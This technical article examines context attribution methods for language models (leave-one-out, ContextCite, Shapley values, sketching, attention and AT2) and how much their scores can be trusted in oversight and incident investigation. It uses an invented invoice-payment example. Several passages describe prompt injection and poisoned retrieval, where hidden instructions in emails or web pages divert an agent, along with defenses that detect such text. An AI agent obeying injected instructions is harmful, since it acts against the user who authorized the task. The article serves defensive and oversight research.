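# Context attribution as evidence in oversight decisions: how far it can be trusted

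## What context attribution is and which decisions it is asked to support

Context attribution scores the parts of a language model's input by how much each one contributed to a given output. The input, or context, is all the text the model has when it writes, including the user's question. A chatbot that answers a question about the news first fetches articles and adds them to the context. An agent, which is a language model with tools that let it act, adds every file it opens and every database record it looks up. When an answer is wrong, or when an agent is about to send money, people want to know which of those texts the output came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defined the task under its present name, and within two years other researchers were building such scores into security filters for agents.

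### Probabilities, sources and scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product. With C for the context, Q for the user's query and r₁ to rₙ for the tokens of the response R:

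p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long outputs have tiny probabilities, so researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (about −1.02 here). The probability measures how likely the model was to write those words after that input, not whether they are true.

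A source is one part of the input that receives a score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences, but a source can also be a document, a paragraph, a tool result or a single word. Retrieved documents already have boundaries. For other inputs, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone has to mark the boundaries by hand. This choice affects what a reader can learn from the scores. If a whole email gets one score, the reader can't tell how much of it comes from the greeting and how much from the line with an account number.

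A scorer is any method that takes the sources and an output and returns one number per source. *ContextCite* formally requires only that the number signify the source's importance to generating the output. The most direct scorer deletes one source and records how far the log-probability of the output falls (a fall of 2.3 means the output became ten times less likely). Others fit a simple model to the results of many random deletions, or compute scores from the language model's internal weights and gradients.

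Context attribution keeps the output fixed, so a score doesn't show what the model would have written with a different context. Each set of scores also applies to only one output. The parts of the context can rank quite differently for the second sentence of an answer than for the first. Scoring the second sentence alone means replacing p(R | C, Q) with the probability of that sentence given the context, the query and the response so far.

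### What caused a statement and what supports it

Worledge and colleagues noticed that researchers used "attribution" to mean two different things. Those working on citations meant finding a text that supports a statement (corroborative attribution), while those working on training data meant finding the examples that led the model to produce the statement (contributive attribution).

Corroboration and contribution are tested differently. A source corroborates a statement if the statement appears in it word for word, fairly paraphrases something in it, or follows logically from what it contains. The result doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement. Contribution, however, is a counterfactual claim about a particular model. For Worledge and colleagues, the counterfactual was a model trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the question to the context, where the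 experiment takes far less compute because running a model again without one paragraph requires no new training.

Contributive and corroborative attribution can give different results when a model misreads something. Suppose a report in the context contains the sentence "Sales fell to 12 million euros in March", and the model writes that sales fell *by* 12 million euros in March. The sentence caused the model's statement, since the model would hardly have produced the figure without it, but does not support that statement. A corroborative method would probably find no source, because nothing in the report implies the claim, whereas a contributive method should identify the sentence the model misread. The contributive result is more useful to anyone trying to correct the error.

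Conversely, a passage that plainly supports the answer can score near zero when the model already knows the fact from training (its in-weight knowledge), because deleting the passage changes little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trace this to an ambiguity in "contribute". The word can refer to the text of a passage or to the knowledge the text carries, and scorers that perturb the input measure only the text.

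The gap between what influences an output and what supports it is wider for agents, because their outputs include actions as well as claims. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and analyze agent runs, gives the example of a false item in an agent's memory that causes an action but supports nothing. The survey also warns against inferring influence from a log. A log shows that a tool returned a result before the agent acted, but testing whether the action depended on that result requires something like removing the result and replaying the run.

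### Faithful scores and plausible ones

The discussion so far assumes that the scores are right. Their faithfulness is how well they match what the model relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. An implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

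Inspecting the scores cannot establish whether they reflect what the model relied on. Someone who already knew that would not need the scores, so judging that a ranking "looks right" measures only its plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the scores than without them is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because the nicer-looking ones would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its output.

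The sales example also shows that scores can be both faithful and plausible when the statement is false. A faithful scorer ranks the misread sentence first. That ranking looks right because the sentence and the statement share almost all their words, so a reader in a hurry may well take it as confirmation of the figure.

Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers test faithfulness through proxies, for instance by deleting the top-ranked sources and checking whether the output becomes much less likely. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, so that a method could count as faithful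 enough for a given model and task, or perhaps only for certain inputs.

"Faithful" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. In work on hallucination, it often means that an output sticks to the input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A summary can be faithful to its article in that sense even if its attribution scores are very inaccurate.

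### Four decisions that draw on the scores

Someone who has to accept or reject an answer needs to know whether it is true or, failing that, whether the documents support it. These are corroborative questions, and Worledge and colleagues class question answering and fact checking as uses of corroborative attribution. Scores for how much each source influenced the answer can still help by showing where to look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources behind it do not support it. They took answers by Llama-3-8B, a small model, to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They then gave the same model only the highest-scoring sources for each answer and had it judge whether the answer was correct. It separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it had the entire context. Some of that gain may come from the shorter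 text, since models of that generation often struggled to find what mattered in a long one. The scores only selected the evidence, and the model judged support in a separate step.

A passage can support a response without being true. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries in its search results, once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in reply to a question about cheese that would not stick. The context included a joke comment from Reddit, which caused the advice and, taken literally, also supported it. A reader needed to know that the comment was a joke.

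An approver, the person who must allow or refuse an output or a proposed action, often has to judge more than a claim. The pressing cases are privileged actions, meaning those with outside effects, such as sending, paying, writing or deleting. The approver needs to know whether the user asked for the action, whether its details are correct, and whether some text in the context has diverted the agent from its task. Evidence of influence helps with the last question but does not settle what the user authorized. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that has to pay Alice may need to look up her account number, which then shapes the payment without giving the lookup tool any authority over who gets paid.

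Law may soon add to the demand for such evidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) calls for people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that an amendment has delayed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Article 14 does not specify an interpretation method, and attribution scores are one of several candidates.

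Software can also act on the scores without human review. The usual worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as though they came from the user. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defense that computes leave-one-out scores when an agent is about to take a privileged action. If an untrusted segment of the context outweighs the user's request, the defense sanitizes that segment. Otherwise it doesn't intervene, which saves time and avoids disrupting harmless tasks. A stricter defense could refuse the action. In both cases the decision should depend on whether the user authorized the action, and influence is only a proxy for that. A human approver who sees a strange ranking can read the email, but an automatic defense that uses only the scores needs a threshold, set in advance, for how much outside influence is too much.

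Influence is closest to what an investigator needs when tracing an incident afterwards, because the bad output already exists and the question is which text led to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted injected instructions in contexts and found that their method ranked the injection as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM, a scorer for long contexts, identified 89% of the malicious texts that the PoisonedRAG attack had inserted among the documents for one question-answering dataset. These are good results, but the experimenters knew there was malicious text to find. A real investigator may not know whether there is any, and the incident may not involve an attacker.

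Finding the text that influenced an agent does not fully explain an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, design and surrounding software), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent handles all this). Suppose an injection in a malicious web page gets an agent to send private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, but if the developer failed to filter the agent's inputs, that failure is a system factor, and no ranking of sources will reveal it.

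The investigator also needs the original text. Ezell and colleagues consider the model's complete inputs necessary for reconstructing an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a single input and output may not be enough, because an agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of steps. The AI Act requires operators to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who plants material gradually may go unnoticed for longer, and by then the context an investigator would want to score could be gone.

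### The invoice case

An invented case makes the approver's position concrete. A user asks an agent to pay a supplier's March invoice. The agent's context holds four sources:

- the user's request;
- an invoice record, which includes the supplier's bank details;
- a ledger copy with the same bank details;
- an email from the supplier.

The agent proposes the payment. Before any money moves, an approver sees the proposal and the four sources, ranked by attribution score, and must allow or refuse the payment.

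## Scoring sources by removing them

Methods that score sources by removing them differ in how many they remove at once and in how they turn the results into a score for each source.

### The leave-one-out score

The leave-one-out score of a source sᵢ is the fall in the log-probability of the output when that source alone is missing:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

Software gives the model the shortened context followed by the original output and reads off the probability of each token in that output, so the model generates no new text. Each run is called a forward pass. A context with n sources takes n + 1 passes, one with every source present and one for each removal. A score near zero means the output was about as likely without the source. A negative score means removing the source made the output more likely, which could happen if the source contradicted the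 answer.

In TracLLM, Wang and colleagues define the score with probabilities instead of their logarithms. Both versions rank the sources of a given output in the same order, but the logarithm separates large effects better. Falls from 0.80 to 0.02 and from 0.80 to 0.0002 differ little when measured by subtracting probabilities (0.78 and 0.7998), but on the log scale they are 3.69 and 8.29.

The same subtraction works for a single statement, with the earlier part of the response held fixed. It also works for part of an action, because an agent's tool call is text too, made up of the tool's name and its arguments (such as a payee, an amount and an account number). The score for one argument is:

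score(sᵢ) = log p(argument | C, Q, call so far) − log p(argument | C without sᵢ, Q, call so far)

Scoring a single argument of a payment call is often more informative than scoring the whole call, which mixes the decision to pay with the details of the payment. But it can miss the original source when the model draws on its own earlier output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may get no sources, since the model can work out the age from the first. The same problem arises when an agent copies an account number into its notes before making the call. The argument then follows from the notes, so someone tracing the number would have to score the notes as well.

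### The invoice case, one removal at a time

Suppose that in the invoice case the model gives the proposed payment a probability of 0.80 when all four sources are present. Four more passes produce the scores:

| Source removed | Probability of the payment | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.02 | 3.69 |
| Invoice record | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| Ledger copy | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| Email from the supplier | 0.76 | 0.05 |

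Trinh and colleagues convert leave-one-out scores into shares by setting negative scores to zero and dividing each score by the total. Here, that would give the request a share of about 97%.

The rest of the ranking is odd. The email scores twice as high as either of the two records that hold the bank details, yet the agent could hardly have filled in the payment without those details. An approver who read the list as an order of importance would conclude that the email shaped the payment more than the invoice did. The arithmetic is correct, so the odd ranking must come from what a single removal measures.

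### Removing many sources at random

ContextCite, the scorer that Cohen-Wang and colleagues built, removes about half the sources at a time and works out afterwards which ones mattered. It has four steps:

1. Flip a fair coin for every source and delete the sources that come up tails. Repeat this to get, say, 32 different shortened contexts.
2. For each shortened context, record the probability p that the model gives to the original output.
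3. Convert each p to the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present, and read its weights as the scores.

The linear model, called the surrogate, predicts b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not, so wᵢ is how much source i's presence raises the prediction. Step 3 uses the logit scale, which has no limit in either direction, because a sum of weights can be any number while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. On this scale, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 1.39 and 0.02 becomes −3.89.

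With 98 sources and 32 observations, ordinary regression has no unique solution. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. That makes sense only if few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles, counting a source as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Few sources were usually relevant, even in long contexts.

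Their example is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, drawn from a context of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. When the researchers plotted the surrogate's predictions against the model's behavior, the points fell into four clusters, depending on whether both sentences, only the first, only the second or neither remained in the context. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which is why a linear surrogate fitted well after just 32 removals.

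So few random removals are enough because, in theory, the number needed grows only in proportion to k × log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. Going from 100 sources to 10,000 doubles that number if k stays the same, whereas leave-one-out needs a hundred times as many removals. Contexts of several hundred sentences are common enough for this to matter, and the longest article in one of the datasets had 872.

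The researchers estimate that attribution with 32 removals takes 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. But the passes can run in parallel, and the same passes can be used to attribute every statement in a response.

A leave-one-out score measures what a source adds when every other source is present, while a ContextCite weight reflects what it adds on average when about half of the others are missing. The two can therefore differ without either being wrong. On the accuracy measures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, ContextCite with 32 random removals did at least as well as leave-one-out. They expect its linear surrogate to fail when many sources carry the same information.

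### Averaging over removal orders

Sources can also depend on one another in the opposite way, by being useful only together. Wang and colleagues imagine a context with the sentences "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", from which a model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the conclusion has a probability of 0.1 with neither sentence, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. Leave-one-out, in plain probabilities, gives each sentence a score of 0.7, for a total of 1.4, although the two together raised the probability by only 0.8.

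The sources' Shapley values add up to exactly 0.8. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here, the method removes the sources one at a time until none are left and records how far the probability falls with each removal. It repeats this for every possible order, and a source's Shapley value is the average fall when that source is removed. In the example, removing either sentence first lowers the probability by 0.7, and removing the other then lowers it by 0.1, so each gets 0.4.

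Written out for n sources, with v(A) for the probability (or log-probability) of the output when only the sources in A are present:

φ(sᵢ) = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A with sᵢ) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of the other sources. The fraction is the share of removal orders in which exactly the sources in A are left right after sᵢ is removed. The values always add up to the difference between the full context and the empty one, which neither leave-one-out nor ContextCite guarantees.

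The drawback is the amount of computation. Four sources have 16 subsets, which is manageable, but 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹. In practice, researchers sample some random orders, each of which takes roughly one pass per source. According to Wang and colleagues, sampling too few orders gives poor estimates, and sampling enough takes a lot of computation when the context is long.

Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, fits a linear surrogate as ContextCite does but gives the most weight to contexts with nearly all or nearly none of the sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to retrieved documents, allowing ten model calls per document. It notes that Kernel SHAP assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when one search retrieved them all to answer the same question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the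 two ways of fitting the surrogate and found that ContextCite's equal weighting identified more influential sources, especially with few removals.

TracLLM averages only a text's largest effects, for instance the top 20%, because the smaller ones dilute its score. "Alice is taller than Bob", for example, adds little in the orders where the other sentence has already been removed. TracLLM also avoids scoring every text separately. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it scores ten groups of 20, keeps the best five groups, splits each in half and repeats. It reaches single texts in about six rounds. This shortcut depends on an influential text making its whole group look influential.

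*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to decide which passages to drop from a context, found leave-one-out reasonable on a small compute budget but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values. The extra computation for Shapley values hardly matters when a person is approving one payment with four sources, since 16 passes cover every possible subset.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

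Long contexts are another matter. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made leave-one-out affordable for them by combining several savings.

The first is caching. A language model processes text from left to right, and its internal results for a token don't depend on anything that comes later. When the software removes the tenth of 20 sources, it can therefore reuse the results for the first nine. In theory this halves the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, with no change in the scores apart from rounding errors.

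Removing sources in groups saves more computation but makes the scores approximate. AttriBoT first scores each paragraph by removing it, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then scores only the sentences inside them. With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping two paragraphs means about 20 removals instead of 50, and half of those run on a much shorter context. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the two had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents.

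Using a smaller stand-in model reduces computation the most. The large model still writes the answer, and the small one only estimates how likely that answer is with and without each source. On the same dataset, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.88. A small model can also filter the sources first, so that the large model rescores only those that remain. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked sources included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's scores. These figures come from models of one family answering questions about documents, and stand-ins from a different family did somewhat worse.

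Together the savings made attribution more than 300 times faster, so that scoring an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Mean average precision, which here measures how close to the top of the ranking a method places the sentences that human annotators marked as important, fell by only 10% compared with exact leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues also report that their shortcuts agree better with the annotators than with the large model's own scores, so the 10% probably understates the error in identifying what the large model relied on.

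### How few model calls can be enough

None of these savings comes with a guarantee for real language models. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee that holds under a condition. Its algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε model calls. This number does not depend on how many sources there are, so for a given accuracy, a context of a million tokens needs no more calls than one of a hundred thousand.

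The method starts by giving every source a dial, wᵢ, that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted). In a language model, turning the dial reduces the attention that later tokens pay to the source. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the output at a given setting of all the dials. A leave-one-out test sets one dial to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. Around the full context, φ has a series expansion:

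φ(w) = φ(0) + (terms in single dials) + (terms in pairs of dials) + (terms in triples) + …

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, computes all the first-order terms at once. These terms describe the effect of slightly reducing a source's influence rather than removing it entirely. Higher-order terms also matter, but there are nʳ of them at order r, far too many to compute.

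The algorithm therefore turns all the dials at once in a random direction and records how the gradient changes. Each measurement, called a sketch, mixes information about every source. To recover the terms for one source, the algorithm multiplies each sketch by a power of that source's random component and averages over several sketches, discarding the extreme values. The other sources' contributions cancel out on average.

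The condition is stability, which means that the series dies out quickly. If ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the overall size of the coefficients of order r (the square root of the sum of their squares), the guarantee requires

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α / 4ʳ

with a constant α that does not depend on the length of the context. It follows that a few orders are enough, since later ones contribute almost nothing. It also follows that the total amount of interaction has a fixed limit, however many sources share it. Only a limited number of sources, depending on ε and not on n, can have enough of it to make their estimates noisy. The algorithm finds those sources and removes them one by one in the ordinary way. The sketches cover all the others together, which is why the number of calls need not grow with the context.

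Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method that accesses the model only through such calls can do better by more than a constant factor. They considered functions of the form φ(w) = wᵀAw, where A is a random symmetric matrix. The leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of A, and each call reveals only the product of A with a vector or two. After too few calls, much of the diagonal is still random, so any estimate will probably be far off for at least one entry. This bound does not rule out a better method that inspects the model's internal structure directly.

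With the constants in the proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, sketching takes about 19,500 calls, so removing sources one at a time takes less computation for any context with fewer sources than that. Each sketching call also takes more computation than a forward pass, because it computes gradients and higher derivatives. The constants are surely larger than necessary, and the experiment used only eight sketches per trial. But the experiment was very small, with 12 short passages and a model of 1 billion parameters, and Liaw and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They directly evaluated the one passage that held the answer and sketched the other 11. The estimated coefficients did shrink over the first four orders, as stability predicts, but it is an open question whether they also do so for large models reading long agent transcripts. Even a perfect sketch only reproduces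 the leave-one-out values, so in the invoice case it would still rank the email above the bank records.

### Choices that change the scores

Two people can apply the same formula to the same output and get different numbers because they set up the removals differently.

One choice is the size of a source. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words instead of sentences, ContextCite still matched or outperformed the alternatives, but its scores predicted the effects of removal less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through agent conversations, compared sentences with words for three attention-based scorers and found that the effect depended on the scorer. Sentences were the better choice for two, and the third became impractical with words.

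A reviewer also has to decide what to put in place of a removed source. Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Deletion can cause bigger problems in an agent's context, where it may leave a tool call without a result, which the model may rarely have seen in training. A placeholder such as "[result removed]" fills the gap, but the model may also react to the placeholder.

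*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that results can depend on whether text is deleted or replaced. It tested whether words that a scorer had marked as important preserved a model's prediction better than random words did, with the rest of the text either deleted or replaced with words from other examples. For one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the marked words beat the random ones 86% of the time under deletion and 43% under replacement. Most gaps were much smaller, and on long movie reviews replacement usually gave the higher figure. Still, the choice changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons. These were tests of single words in classification tasks, where removing most of the text leaves it barely readable. Removing one document out of twenty disrupts the input less. Even so, similar scores from deletion and replacement are better evidence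 than a score from only one of them.

Reviewers often can't make the third choice themselves. All the methods above require the probability that the model assigns to a given output, and the sketching algorithm also needs its gradients, but providers of closed models may return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) handles that case by having the model write a new output after each removal and measuring how similar it is to the original, instead of how likely the original still is. This introduces randomness, because a model can write different outputs from the same context. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that some defining properties of Shapley values can then fail.

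The invoice case shows how much information is lost. Without the request, the agent would almost never propose the payment, and a handful of runs would reveal that. Removing the invoice record lowers the probability that it proposes the payment only from 0.80 to 0.78. A reviewer with access to probabilities could detect that drop in two passes, but one counting payments would need roughly 3,300 runs with the record and as many without it.

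Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid the repeated runs in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They collect many prompts and responses from the closed model and train a separate network to recognize which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. A second, smaller network then picks out the influential sentences in a new prompt without calling the closed model. This is fast, but it relies on patterns across past responses and does not test whether removing a sentence would have changed this particular output. Rezaee and colleagues accordingly describe their method as observational attribution, not causal modeling.

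## Scoring sources by attention, gradients and similarity

Some scorers need less computation because they don't repeatedly remove sources. Attention scorers use the attention weights that the model already computes as it writes. Gradient scorers measure how sensitive the output's probability is to small changes in the input. Similarity scorers compare the text of the output with the text of each source. Because these methods don't test what happens when a source is removed, their scores are evidence of what caused an output only under further assumptions.

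### What an attention weight measures

A language model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates that vector layer by layer. Attention is the step in which one token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. For the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector q. Every token i up to that position has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. With d for the length of the query and key vectors:

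λᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

head output = Σ λᵢ vᵢ

The softmax function makes the attention weights λᵢ positive and makes them add up to 1. A token with a weight of 0.3 has its value vector multiplied by 0.3 before the vectors are added together. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes.

A source's attention score is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens, averaged over the output tokens and combined across heads. Liu and colleagues summed over all heads and layers, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged over them in the ContextCite experiments. Both methods give the same ranking, and both favor long sources because they have more tokens to add up. Dividing by length would instead penalize a long document in which only one line mattered.

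Such a score is evidence of cause only if a token's weight is roughly proportional to its effect and the information at that token comes from the source the token belongs to, but neither condition generally holds.

A token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives the opening token of the context a weight of 0.6 and a digit of the account number a weight of 0.1. If their value vectors have lengths 1 and 8, their contributions have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, so the digit contributes more despite having a sixth of the weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

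These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes attention sinks as tokens that receive a very large share of attention while carrying little information. The sink is usually the marker at the start of a text. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found that in five models the value vector at the sink was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head.

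Ignoring the first token does not solve the problem. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model in which tokens more than a thousand positions into the context behaved normally up to layer 22 and then turned into sinks. A source containing such a token would score high for reasons unrelated to its content. Discarding every sink is not safe either, because a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output, as *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

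The other assumption fails because tokens absorb information from the text before them. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether a full stop can carry the content of its sentence. They gave a model a prompt beginning "Dave is nice." and replaced its internal vector at the first full stop with the one from a prompt beginning "Ben is purple." Then they asked whether Ben was purple. In a DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the transplanted sentence was about 20% for most layers but around 60% for layer 4. The swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2, full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good answers in 5 of 12 layers. These were small models trained on simple logic puzzles, so the results may not hold for large ones. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) supports them, though, since removing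 punctuation and common function words from prompts consistently lowered models' scores on its tests.

When a full stop's token holds a summary of its own sentence, adding up the weights over the whole sentence credits attention on the full stop to that sentence. This does not help when information moves from one source to another. In the invoice case, suppose the ledger copy comes after the invoice record. By the middle layers, the ledger's tokens may hold information taken from the invoice, so high attention to the ledger doesn't establish that the agent relied on the ledger's own text.

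Attention rollout tries to trace information back to where it entered the model by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a version that replaces each layer's average attention matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, to account for the part of each vector that bypasses attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers between attention steps.

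### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had for years published attention weights as heatmaps, usually suggesting that the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

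The agreement was weak. On movie reviews, the average rank correlation (0 for no agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, neither correlation exceeded 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than attention did with either. In a simpler network without recurrence, the correlation between attention and gradients on the movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrence weakened the agreement because it could mix information from all the other words into each word's vector before the network computed its attention weights.

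They then shuffled the attention weights at random, which often barely changed the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the network still classified the review as negative with the same confidence. Hospital records of diabetes patients were an exception. Predictions there probably depended on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

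Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights from outside the network, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. A network learns the components that compute its attention weights together with the rest of its components. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

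In their own tests, they first checked whether each task needed attention by forcing the network to give every word the same weight. On two news-classification tasks, it did almost as well as before (an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them). If a task doesn't need attention, changing the attention weights cannot show whether attention explains anything. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points, and on some data the attention weights differed a good deal between runs. This makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.

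In the test most favorable to attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the recurrent network and fixed them in a much simpler network that looked at each word on its own. On the diabetes records, the simple network reached an F1 score of 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.40 with equal weights. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter also managed to train complete networks that made the same predictions as the original with different attention. However, the weights could not move as far from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's search, and in most cases they worked poorly in the simple network.

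Much of the original criticism still stands. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing, and their last experiment confirmed that networks can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either. A reasonable reading is that attention can point to useful words without establishing why the model gave its answer. A heatmap alone is therefore not evidence that removing the highlighted text would have changed the answer.

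Both papers studied classifiers with a single attention layer. In a model with a thousand heads, plain averaging is a problem in practice because it gives every head equal weight, even though different heads attend to different things.

### Learning which heads to use

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a report on a football game. A model correctly wrote that a kicker's field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards long. One attention head put high weight on exactly those three numbers in the report, while two others put high weight on seemingly unrelated words. When the weights were averaged over all heads, an apparently arbitrary token scored highest.

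Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θ_ℓh × Attn_ℓh(s)

where Attn_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the source, summed over its tokens and averaged over the output, and θ_ℓh is the learned coefficient for that head. Setting all the coefficients equal gives average attention, which is where the training starts. Training repeats ContextCite's random removals on many examples, 32 for each, except that the software hides tokens from attention instead of deleting them. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the resulting probabilities as well as possible. ContextCite fits a new surrogate for every output, whereas AT2 fits one set of coefficients and reuses it.

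Training AT2 on 2,000 examples takes about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite with 32 removals could attribute 2,000 answers with the same number of passes, so AT2 saves computation only when there are more than 2,000 answers to check. After training, scoring took less than half the time of a single forward pass in the researchers' test, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

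The scores were about as good as those from a surrogate fitted to each output using many removals, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model for which average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. In another test, keeping only the highest-scoring passages for HotpotQA questions improved the model's answers more than selecting passages using ContextCite-style scores.

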